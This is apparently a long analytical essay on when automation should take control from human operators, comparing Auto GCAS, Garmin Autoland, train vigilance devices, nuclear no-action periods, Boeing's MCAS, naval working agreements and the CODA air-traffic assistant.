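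The development team had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The team used these flights to work out how close to impact an automatic recovery must begin for pilots not to find it a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground.

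Suppose the budget is 2 seconds. If errors in the aircraft's position and the terrain map require a safety margin of 1.5 seconds, the system can avoid the ground without annoying the pilot. If they require 3 seconds, it must either annoy pilots or sometimes act too late, and the order of priorities favours the latter.

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns the idea into a mathematical test. An activation counts as nuisance-free only if at least one control input reaches its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system could have waited longer.

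Fabara notes that the pilot can also end the recovery at any time. If the pilot does not intervene, the system returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, so the takeover lasts seconds. Popular Science reports two rescues over Nevada in which unconscious pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals, as minimums, when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In 2012 the Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of its F-16s, so it has already saved more people than expected. The AFRL,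 the Air Force laboratory that helped to develop the system, had counted 11 pilots saved by July 2020. Either saves have become rarer since then or the published total is out of date.

The record of needless activations is much thinner. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, but those tests show that the system acts when it should, not whether it also activates needlessly. Lockheed Martin publishes no count of needless activations in service to compare with the number of saves. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was its ability to avoid false alarms. These pilots had helped to test it, so squadron pilots might be less forgiving.

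Even a trigger that doesn't measure the pilot can change how the pilot flies. In Auto GCAS, two arrows on the pilot's display move together as an automatic recovery approaches, and test pilots liked being able to anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, trusting the system to save them. A pilot who did so would be depending on satellite positioning and on a terrain database that might be wrong.

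### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots stopped answering the radio. The plane flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota. The accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. Anyone aboard can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, with only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

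That activation happened on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when its cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the emergency systems engaged when the cabin pressure fell below a set level. The pilots could have cancelled the automation, but they left it on and watched it land the plane near Denver.

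Loss of cabin pressure leads to Autoland only if nobody responds. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains that the loss first starts an automatic descent, by default to 15,000 feet, and that Autoland follows if nobody has cancelled the descent by the time it ends. The US FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that the system checks for a response from the pilot before it activates.

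Autoland then broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The Civil Aviation Authority lists this phrase among the system's pre-programmed messages, so no sensor had found anything wrong with the pilots. The software's data showed that the cabin had lost pressure and that nobody had cancelled it. Two unconscious pilots would have produced the same data as two masked pilots who had decided to let the automation fly.

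The message misled people on the ground. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes a controller who told another pilot that the King Air had no radio. Another crew had heard one of the King Air's pilots on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask. The Air Current reports that the pilots could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland. The tower eventually cleared the aircraft to land on any runway "if you can hear me". AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* describes a video of two people stepping out with their bags as the fire engines arrived.

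The inaccurate announcement did little harm here. But a controller who believes that a crew is unconscious has no reason to ask what help they need. An accurate message, such as "Cabin pressure lost, no pilot response, landing automatically", would have cleared the runway just as well. If a trigger doesn't assess the operator's condition, designers should not have the system announce that condition.

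Other people also guessed at the pilots' condition. A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* complained that the aircraft had stayed at 18,000 feet over the mountains for about ten minutes with no cabin pressure, and suggested that fear, not lack of oxygen, might have incapacitated the crew. The commenter was speculating about pilots who had not spoken publicly. The operator gives ordinary reasons for the pilots' choice, including cloud, ice, mountains, an unexplained fault, and a system that they had to accept or cancel as a whole.

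### A rule outside its intended conditions

Garmin and the FAA had assumed that Autoland would fly only when the crew could not. The Air Current explains that this assumption allowed Garmin to certify the system to a lower reliability standard than the automatic landing systems on airliners. When nobody can fly the aircraft, even a fairly unreliable landing system is much better than none.

If the pilots are conscious, Autoland's risk has to be compared with their own. Suppose, using invented figures, that Autoland crashes in 1 emergency landing in 100. For an unconscious crew, it reduces an almost certain crash to a 1% risk. A healthy crew who would crash in 1 such landing in 1,000 would be ten times safer flying the aircraft themselves. But if ice, mountains and an unknown fault raised their risk to 1 in 50, leaving Autoland on would halve it. The pilots' decision could therefore have been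 right for reasons that Garmin's safety case did not cover.

The pilots needed to know the system's limits to make that decision well. Autoland can't abandon a landing and go around if something blocks the runway, and The Air Current found that the King Air's flight manual supplement did not mention this. The supplement also limits Autoland to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation, though a pilot in command may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The Air Current argues that investigators would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using Autoland if the landing had gone wrong.

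Garmin has said it is learning from the event. One improvement would be to let a conscious crew use the radio normally while Autoland flies, which would also give them an easy way to show that they are conscious.

### Waiting for an answer

Railways have dealt with unresponsive drivers for more than a century. The oldest solution is the dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. It assumes that a driver who collapses will release the pedal. On 31 January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal down. The train left the track on a curve at almost twice the speed limit, and seven people died.

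Vigilance devices instead require the driver to do something from time to time. Moving the throttle, braking or sounding the horn restarts a timer. If the timer runs out, the device prompts the driver with a light or a sound, and if no answer follows, it stops the train. US federal rules on these devices, which American railways call alerters, set the timer by a formula:

interval in seconds = 2,400 / speed in miles an hour

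The interval is 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour and a minute at 40 miles an hour. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the formula limits how far a train can travel before the device checks on its driver.

Cars have a similar procedure under UN Regulation 79, the international rules on steering equipment. If a driver takes both hands off the wheel while a lane-keeping system is steering, the car must show a warning within 15 seconds and add a sound within 30. If the driver still doesn't respond, the lane-keeping system must switch off no more than 30 seconds later. That alone would leave an unconscious driver in a moving car with nobody steering. The regulation therefore permits a "risk mitigation function", which can steer the car to a safe stop if the driver is unresponsive. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, sounds warnings and jolts the brakes before it stops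 the car with its hazard lights flashing. The regulation requires that drivers can override such systems by a deliberate action.

A prompt lets the operator immediately correct a mistake. Protesting against a stress reading may only raise it, but a driver who is well can end the procedure by putting a hand on the wheel when prompted.

Repeated prompts separate alert drivers from unconscious ones well. Suppose that an alert train driver misses 1% of prompts. With a prompt every 40 seconds, that is about seven misses in an eight-hour shift, so a device that braked at the first miss would be intolerable. Suppose instead that it waits for three misses in a row. If misses are independent, an alert driver has a one-in-a-million chance of missing any particular three prompts, while an unconscious driver will miss them all. In practice, misses are not independent, because a distraction that makes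 a driver miss one prompt may last long enough to make them miss the next.

A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so waiting for an answer to a prompt suits a driver who has collapsed on a clear motorway but not one who is about to hit a lorry. A pilot dealing with smoke may also be too busy to answer, and the prompt adds another task. The Civil Aviation Authority gives a two-minute delay for cancelling an automatic activation of Autoland, and most crews could find time to cancel within it.

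An answer is also weak evidence that a person is fit to drive. Drivers can learn to reset an alerter out of habit when they are nearly asleep, and a person who can press a button may still be unable to drive. People also cheat these checks. Before the 1986 collision at Hinton, Alberta, which killed 23 people, Canadian freight crews commonly wedged the dead man's pedal down with a heavy object. In 2018, US regulators ordered a company to stop selling a magnetic weight that made a Tesla register a hand on the steering wheel.

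### Thirty minutes without the operator

Nuclear engineers instead design plants that don't need operators for a set time after an accident. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. Canada's design requirements allow at least 30 minutes before operators must act from the control room and an hour before they must act elsewhere in the plant, since someone has to get there first. The safety systems in Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor rely on gravity, natural circulation and stored water to cool the reactor for 72 hours without operators.

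The shorter periods exist because people diagnose an accident badly at first. Dozens of alarms may sound within a minute or two, many of them caused by one fault. In their 1983 handbook of human reliability for the US nuclear regulator, Swain and Guttmann estimated how often a control-room crew would still not have diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time.

| Time since the first signs | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
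|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% |

By these estimates, giving the crew 30 minutes instead of 10 cuts the chance of failure a hundredfold. The estimates rest largely on expert judgment and describe a typical crew, so the factors of ten are only approximate. But a designer needs only the general shape of the curve, and doesn't have to measure the heart rate of the person on duty.

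A no-action period makes it safe for a frightened operator to do nothing, but it doesn't stop an operator from doing the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps automatically began sending water to the reactor. Within about five minutes the operators had cut the flow sharply because they believed, based on an instrument reading, that the system held too much water, but it was losing water through a valve that had stuck open. Preventing that mistake would have required taking authority away from the operators, which is a much bigger step than relieving them of a duty.

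The method also depends on being able to give people more time. An engineer can gain hours by adding a larger water tank to a power station, but nothing comparable can give a pilot at V1 more than a second or two.

### One faulty sensor

A fixed trigger can act on false data, as it did on Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots kept the rest of the task, so MCAS shared control more than it took over. But it was triggered by the same kind of outside event as Auto GCAS.

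The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, the one in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots corrected it with the switches on their control wheels. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again, and it did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, after another false reading, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people.

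A single MCAS activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about half of its available nose-down travel. Boeing had limited the movement in each activation but not the total. MCAS could activate again after the pilots made a correction, so a movement that was survivable once became deadly when repeated.

MCAS did not monitor its pilots, but its safety depended heavily on the assumption in Boeing's safety assessment that they would recognise and counter a wrong activation within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would respond when other alerts came at the same time. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings about speed and height. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had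 no reason to know that the system they were fighting existed.

Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. A safeguard that works when a third pilot happens to be aboard is a poor one, though Boeing could cite that flight as evidence that its assumption was reasonable. The Ethiopian crew also switched the motor off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand.

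Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. A disagreement doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong, so the comparison sometimes switches MCAS off when it would have been useful. Auto GCAS has the same trade-off because its design puts "do no harm" above rescue.

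### The judgment inside the rule

None of these systems estimates whether its operator is stressed, but each contains an assumption about people that its designers made years earlier.

| System | What sets it off | What its designers assumed about people |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The predicted path touches the terrain | A capable pilot would have pulled up by now |
| Autoland after a loss of pressure | The cabin loses pressure and nobody cancels | A crew who don't cancel can't fly |
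| Train vigilance device | The driver does nothing and ignores a prompt | A driver who answers is fit to drive |
| Nuclear no-action period | An accident begins | Crews diagnose accidents poorly at first |
| Original MCAS | One sensor reports a steep angle | Pilots will correct a false activation within seconds |

A fixed trigger therefore moves the judgment from the pilot to the designers, who can take months over it, test it on many people, and show their reasoning to a regulator. The Auto GCAS team had pilots fly at the ground to find out when they would pull up. Boeing could have tested its assumption in a simulator with ordinary airline crews and all the alarms sounding.

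But a designer can't notice during the emergency that the assumption is false. The King Air's pilots were conscious, and the captain at Ypsilanti had an aircraft that would not leave the ground. In both cases the people on board knew something that the rule did not allow for, so they should have a simple way to override a fixed trigger wherever there is time to use one. The damage from a wrong assumption also depends on what the automation does next. A needless recovery by Auto GCAS makes the aircraft climb for a few seconds and a needless train stop causes a delay, whereas MCAS repeatedly pushed an airliner towards the ground.

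Fixed triggers also work only when the danger can be detected without assessing the person's mental state. A mountain, a loss of cabin pressure and an unanswered alarm are easy to detect. But an air traffic controller who is slowly losing track of 15 aircraft may still be answering every call, with no two aircraft yet on a collision course. A rule could limit how many aircraft one controller handles, but the limit would be too low for some controllers and too high for others.

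## Can the operator decide in advance, or another person decide?

Designers who never meet the crew write the rules behind Auto GCAS and Autoland. Operators can also write such rules themselves, a few hours before they apply and for conditions they know. This is advance authorisation, in which the operator or a superior permits a takeover under stated conditions. The most detailed example comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that developed it for naval officers.

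### Two pictures of the same sea

An officer in a warship's command centre sees every ship and aircraft nearby as a "track", a symbol with a position, a speed and other details. Somebody has to identify each track, decide whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and keep watching it. In the system that de Greef and Arciszewski describe, the officer and the computer both do this for every track, and the software stores their conclusions separately. The computer's conclusions are always ready, so in a takeover the ship starts acting on them without waiting for the officer's.

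Work moves from officer to computer at four levels:

- **Advice:** the officer can look up the computer's answer with one key press.
- **Consent:** the computer compares the two answers and alerts the officer when they differ.
- **Veto:** the computer acts on its own answer and tells the officer, who can intervene.
- **System:** the computer does the task alone.

The level of automation can vary with the task and the track. An officer with 34 tracks might let the computer identify 20 airliners but identify the small boats personally.

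De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two reasons for the computer to take over work. The first is general overload, in which case the computer takes the tracks that the officer can most safely stop thinking about and returns them when things are quieter. The second is a single missed item, such as an approaching missile that nobody has engaged. Because the officer may be distracted rather than overloaded, this safety net acts when the object comes within a set range, regardless of workload.

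Range is an imperfect measure of the time left. An aircraft 40 km away will arrive in 160 seconds if it approaches at 250 metres a second, and in 80 seconds at 500 metres a second. A range that leaves the officer plenty of time with the slower aircraft may leave too little with the faster one. A deliberate delay can also trigger the safety net wrongly. De Greef and Arciszewski note that an officer may postpone a decision because it could have far-reaching consequences, which is a good reason to wait before calling an aircraft hostile.

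Overload is harder to detect, even with methods that don't use body sensors. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (2007), de Greef and Arciszewski used the time officers took to acknowledge the computer's messages. One officer averaged 32.9 seconds, so they added the standard error of 3 seconds and set the threshold for help at 35.9 seconds. But a standard error measures the uncertainty in an average, not how much individual answers vary, so ordinary slow answers can easily exceed the threshold. In one scenario, 7 of that officer's 21 answers did. There were also quiet periods with hardly any messages to time.

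The later version, which also takes the tracks into account, treats growing disagreement between officer and computer as a sign of falling performance. This is often right, because the officer hasn't caught up with new data. But an officer who has good reason to distrust the computer's picture will also disagree with it more, and so will appear to be performing worse. Experience can also make an officer appear to perform worse. In an experiment with Dutch naval personnel, warfare officers let more messages pile up than their assistants did, probably because they had been trained to concentrate on the difficult cases.

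### Working agreements

The Dutch design limits the effect of such a mistake. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes "working agreements" in which the user sets a lower and an upper bound on automation in advance, to avoid "unwanted appropriation of responsibility by the machine".

An officer might, for example, allow any level from "advice" to "system" for identifying airliners, but nothing above "consent" for weapons. If the computer then wrongly classifies the officer as overloaded, it can take over identifying some airliners but can't fire without the officer's consent. The agreement makes a wrong reading less harmful, though no less likely, and the officer can work out the worst case before the watch begins.

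*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reports an evaluation with eight naval officers in a realistic simulator. Adaptive automation raised efficiency by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios. The evaluation found no negative side effects, though with only eight participants it could have missed any that weren't large. De Greef and Arciszewski, describing what seems to be the same experiment, add that the officers rated workload and trust no differently with the adaptive system.

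One officer said afterwards that he should have rated his workload at the maximum for much of the time, because he hadn't finished the work. He and others seem to have kept their effort at a comfortable level by watching a smaller area around the ship. This is a good reason not to rely on people to report their own overload, and a fairly good reason to agree beforehand what happens when unidentified tracks pile up.

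The 60% figure is impressive, but it comes from comparing an adaptive system with a non-adaptive one, and some gain is likely whenever a capable computer does part of the job. To measure what the agreements contribute, researchers would have to compare officers who set their own bounds with officers who used bounds set by someone else.

### Aegis modes and plays

American warships have used a coarser kind of advance authorisation since the 1980s. Before any missile appears, the crew can choose how much of the ship's defence to give to the Aegis system. Brookings' *In the Loop* lists four modes. In "semi-automatic", people work with the system to decide when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special", people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to follow them. In "automatic", the system keeps the crew informed but works without them, and in "casualty"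 it does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

The crew writes the if-then rules, called doctrine statements, that Aegis applies to each tracked object's range, height, speed and identity signals. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, explains that crews write these rules for the threats they expect and should update them when the ship moves to another region. A separate key-operated switch disables the missile launchers regardless of the rules.

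Montgomery interviewed operators and found that they distrusted the system partly because they didn't understand how the doctrine statements interacted. This is a serious weakness, because someone who authorises a set of rules without being able to predict what they will do hasn't quite decided anything.

Advance decisions can also be too cautious. Montgomery imagines a destroyer on a peacetime patrol whose captain has decided in advance to keep the launchers switched off. Missiles appear, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost.

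Real cases don't favour one side either. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) blames overloaded commanders for the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. In 2003, however, the US Army's highly automated Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, even though Patriot, like Aegis, lets people take back control quickly. The think tank CNAS (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

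Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a more flexible method, modelled on team sports. A quarterback can call a "play" in a few words because the team has already practised it. Similarly, an operator can call "search this area", add limits such as a zone to avoid, and leave the routes and timing to the automation. The planning happens beforehand, so the request takes little effort when the operator is busy. This partly answers Rouse's objection that overloaded people can't instruct an aid, although someone still has to notice when to call a play.

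Parasuraman, Miller and others tested plays in 2005 with people who supervised simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. People did better when they could use both plays and direct commands. But in an experiment that compared more and less flexible ways of giving orders, flexibility helped with four robots and not with eight. People supervising eight robots may have had no attention left for choosing among the options, roughly as Rouse would have predicted.

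TNO has since brought plays into designs for uncrewed naval boats. At one of the levels in *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), the operator sets goals and constraints, the automation picks a play, and the operator has a limited time to veto it. Before a mission, operators can choose which actions need approval, and they can lock critical ones so that nobody can make them autonomous partway through. However, "human-approved execution" also lets the system act once a visible veto timer runs out, so an operator who freezes would count as having approved the action. The design is still a concept, which four naval experts have assessed.

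### A sample agreement

A working agreement for one patrol might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Identify aircraft in the civilian air lane and keep watching them |
| Condition | More than 25 tracks are within 38 nautical miles, and at least five aircraft in the lane have waited over a minute for an identity |
| Limit | The computer may label aircraft neutral, but not suspect or hostile. It handles at most 15 and has no access to weapons. Any aircraft that leaves the lane or turns towards the ship goes back to the officer at once |
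| Notice | The computer shows each label for 20 seconds before applying it, and the officer can reject it |
| Expiry | After 30 minutes, at the change of watch, or when the ship leaves the patrol area, whichever comes first |
| Who may cancel | The officer on watch or the ship's commander, with one key press, whatever the computer estimates about the officer's workload |

The officer can check the condition by looking at the screen, so no one has to argue later about whether it was met. The number of tracks is also a reasonable sign of demand. When de Greef and Arciszewski gave 18 students scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, the students rated their workload higher with each increase, though the number of hostile tracks rose as well.

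The limit makes it harder to shoot down an airliner by mistake. It also creates a smaller danger, because an attacker could fly along the air lane and be labeled neutral. For this reason, the computer loses its authority over any aircraft that changes course.

Permission should expire because the conditions that justified it can change. Work describes LOCAAS, an American weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried that the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the area and duration of the search. US policy requires such weapons to finish within a time that fits the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get permission again. Returning control of all 15 aircraft to the officer at minute 30 could itself cause an overload, so the sample agreement should also require the computer to return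 them a few at a time.

Deveraux (2026), in a US Army monograph, proposes four headings for decisions about using autonomous weapons: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. The sample covers authority and restrictions. It would also need a signature for accountability, so that investigators know who agreed to it, and evidence for certification that the computer identifies airliners well enough for the job.

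### Why should the calm self bind the stressed one?

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. When he does, they tighten the ropes, and the ship sails past. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment, in which people who expect to choose badly limit their own later choices.

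The case for binding operators to a decision made in advance is strong when they can foresee exactly how their judgment will fail. Ulysses would beg for release whether or not release was wise, so the crew could not treat his begging as evidence that it was. Similarly, pilots who lack oxygen often feel fine as their thinking deteriorates. A pilot who learned this in training could sensibly agree, while still on the ground, that the aircraft should descend after a loss of cabin pressure even if the pilot feels no need for it. Holding the pilot to that agreement also respects the authority that Billings wanted to protect, because the decision is still the pilot's own.

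The trouble is that the Sirens' song gives Ulysses a desire but no useful information about the sea. Emergencies usually bring both. Before takeoff, the captain at Ypsilanti might well have agreed that nobody should brake after V1. Seconds after passing V1, the captain learned that the nose would not rise. A strict agreement would have treated this as the very panic it was written to prevent. (With wax in their ears, Ulysses's crew could not have heard him shout about a rock, either.)

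Calm people are also poor at predicting what they will want under pressure, a problem the economist George Loewenstein called the "hot-cold empathy gap". An agreement made in an office may therefore rest on a mistaken idea of what the emergency will be like. Practice in a simulator should narrow this gap, though a simulator isn't as frightening as a real fire.

Not every agreement is self-binding. Elster later stressed that the people who write constitutions mostly bind others. An airline that makes its pilots sign a takeover agreement as a condition of employment similarly binds others, and it shouldn't describe the agreement as the pilots' own choice.

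How firmly an agreement should bind depends on why people try to cancel. Suppose that stressed operators try to cancel 100 takeovers that they had agreed to. In 30 cases they know something new, and ignoring them costs 50 units each. In the other 70 they are confused, and obeying them costs 20 units each. The total losses are:

- nobody can cancel: 30 × 50 = 1,500
- one press cancels: 70 × 20 = 1,400
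- cancelling takes two deliberate steps, which stop 10% of the informed operators and 60% of the confused ones: 3 × 50 + 28 × 20 = 710

With these figures, making cancellation slightly awkward is much better than forbidding it or making it effortless. The result depends on having time for two steps and on confused people finding them harder than informed people do. The second condition seems likely to hold for someone short of oxygen but is much less certain for someone who is merely frightened.

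### A button for the passengers

The operator can also leave the decision to somebody else. *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* (Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx, 2018) proposes agreements for disaster teams of people and robots. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* adds a team leader, who agrees with a first responder and an AI agent on whom to involve and how to notify them if worsening weather threatens the responder, and on whether a robot may take over the responder's task.

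On some coaches in Japan, a passenger can decide to hand control to an automated system. The transport ministry published guidelines in 2016 for systems that stop a vehicle when its driver becomes incapacitated, and Hino began selling coaches with such a system in 2018. The driver has an emergency button, and others are near the front passenger seats. Pressing one makes the coach brake to a stop while lights and sounds warn people inside and outside. Hino later added a version that can detect a collapsed driver by itself.

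A driver with chest pains needs to press the button only once, whereas Bailey's students had to ask again every 10 seconds. When a passenger presses it, the coach waits briefly before braking so that a healthy driver can cancel. This is a takeover with a veto window, but a person starts it. The wait should stop most pranks and mistakes, and an unconscious driver can't cancel. But a confused driver can cancel too, and passengers would then have to persuade the driver or press again.

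The wait and gentle braking take time. Suppose a coach travels at 90 km/h, waits 3 seconds and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, which is gentle enough not to throw people from their seats. It takes 13 seconds to stop and covers 200 metres, 75 of them before the brakes come on. That may be fine on a straight motorway but may not be on a bend, because the simplest systems brake without steering.

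The ministry wrote its guidelines before any coach had the button, so it had no record of false presses. A fair evaluation would need to count both rescues and false presses, including any that stopped a coach in a motorway lane and led to a crash behind it. It would also need to count the times when passengers saw the driver collapse and nobody pressed the button, perhaps because each expected someone else to.

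Passengers can easily recognise a driver slumped over the wheel, but they have trouble recognising overload, because a driver who is falling behind in heavy traffic looks much like one who is concentrating.

### Colleagues and people on the ground

A trained colleague can notice subtle signs of trouble. De Greef and Arciszewski consider it more feasible for a colleague to decide when automation should take over than for the operator to decide, because an overloaded operator would probably neglect the extra job of asking for help.

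A colleague who notices the problem must also act on it. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, airline captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the simulated ground because the first officer did not take control. Many airlines now teach that if the pilot who is flying fails to respond properly to two challenges, the other pilot takes over, and can then use the autopilot. Because this rule is agreed in advance, a junior pilot doesn't have to decide on the spot whether it is acceptable to overrule a captain.

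Colleagues in the same cockpit share its dangers. In August 2005, the cabin of Helios Airways Flight 522 failed to pressurise after takeoff from Cyprus. The captain radioed an engineer on the ground, who was not short of oxygen and rightly asked whether the pressurisation panel was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking where to find some circuit breakers. The engineer had no instruments that showed the crew's condition and no way to make the aircraft descend. Both pilots lost consciousness, and the aircraft eventually crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people aboard.

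A ground supervisor with both might have saved the flight. Researchers have studied such a role for airliners with a single pilot, but a supervisor would respond too slowly to an engine failure at V1. The supervisor has to notice the problem, call the pilot, wait for an answer and send a command, any of which can take longer than the second or two available. A supervisor who looks after several flights may also be busiest when the pilots are, because one storm can affect all the flights.

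Someone deciding from a distance also has trouble seeing how a decision will affect the crew. Inagaki describes an air traffic controller who, because of strong winds, tells a crew to land from the opposite direction. The new approach crosses mountains and has no equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots must switch off the autopilot and fly by hand under time pressure. The order is reasonable, but it gives the pilots a stressful task that they had arranged for automation to do.

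The power to take over from outside also creates a risk of misuse. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people. A supervisor on the ground with authority over the autopilot could perhaps have prevented the crash. But with that authority, a malicious supervisor, or an intruder in the airline's computers, could take control from healthy crews, on more than one aircraft at a time.

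Even an honest and attentive supervisor may add little if their only evidence is the automation's own reading. De Greef and Arciszewski expect a colleague to need independent measurements of workload. Take an overload alarm that has a 32% chance of being true, like those of the detector that was right nine times out of ten. A supervisor who sees only the alarm and approves the takeover will be right 32% of the time. Now suppose that the supervisor also listens to the radio, that overloaded pilots miss 60% of calls and that coping pilots miss 10%. If the pilot misses the next call, the probability of overload rises to

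0.32 × 0.60 / (0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.10) = 0.192 / 0.26 ≈ 74%

The improvement comes entirely from the radio call. It would shrink if the automation's estimate already included missed calls, because the supervisor would then be counting the same evidence twice. It would also shrink if reading "pilot overloaded" led the supervisor to hear every pause on the radio as a missed call.

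## If the system does read the operator, what keeps that reading from deciding?

A fixed rule or a supervisor may miss an air traffic controller who is slowly losing track of the traffic. A European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026 therefore designed CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), which reads the state of controllers who handle aircraft between airports. In an early official description, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the assistant assesses a controller's stress and attention and then "would decide how to act". The later design tries to limit the effect of that assessment.

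*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* describes three modes.

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task and waits for approval | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task and allows a short time for a veto | CODA gets the task |

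Proactive-Light is at about level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Proactive-Strong at about level 6. Inagaki holds that humans lose final authority between those two levels, so it matters a great deal what can cause CODA to move from Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong.

### Tasks that stay with the controller

CODA can take only non-critical support tasks, such as a routine change to the code that identifies an aircraft on radar, or preparations for passing a flight to the next sector. The controller is always responsible for keeping aircraft a safe distance apart and for handling conflicts between aircraft, holding instructions and emergencies. If two aircraft might be in conflict, CODA may not take any task that involves them. No stress reading can change these limits, so a wrong reading should cause annoyance at worst.

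However, the boundary depends on what the controller is trying to do. CODA may help with a speed change meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but not with the same change meant to keep two aircraft apart. The designers acknowledge that the software may not detect the controller's plan. A controller might be delaying an instruction to keep several options open, while the software detects only that a routine task has not been done.

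### How the scores choose the mode

CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). A mental state of 3 means that the controller seems to have little capacity to spare. The software rates each of the three as it is now and as it is likely to be soon, then combines the two ratings:

score = weight of present × present level + weight of forecast × predicted level

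The two weights add up to 1. If traffic is at 2 now, the forecast is 3, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the traffic score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. CODA then uses the highest of the three scores to choose the mode.

The designers give the thresholds as symbols, so the values here are invented. CODA switches from Manual to Proactive-Light when the score rises to 2, and to Proactive-Strong when it reaches 2.5. It returns to Proactive-Light when the score falls to 2, and to Manual when it falls to 1.5. The score must stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, so a brief spike has no effect.

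The sensing software also estimates how reliable its reading is. If the estimate is too low, CODA ignores the mental-state score and can't enter Proactive-Strong, so a loose electrode can't cause a takeover. But a loose electrode could still deprive the controller of help, because under the published switching rules, losing the reading also moves CODA from Proactive-Light to Manual, even in heavy traffic. Elsewhere, the designers allow a version that stays in Proactive-Light. That seems better, since a recommendation based on traffic doesn't need an electrode.

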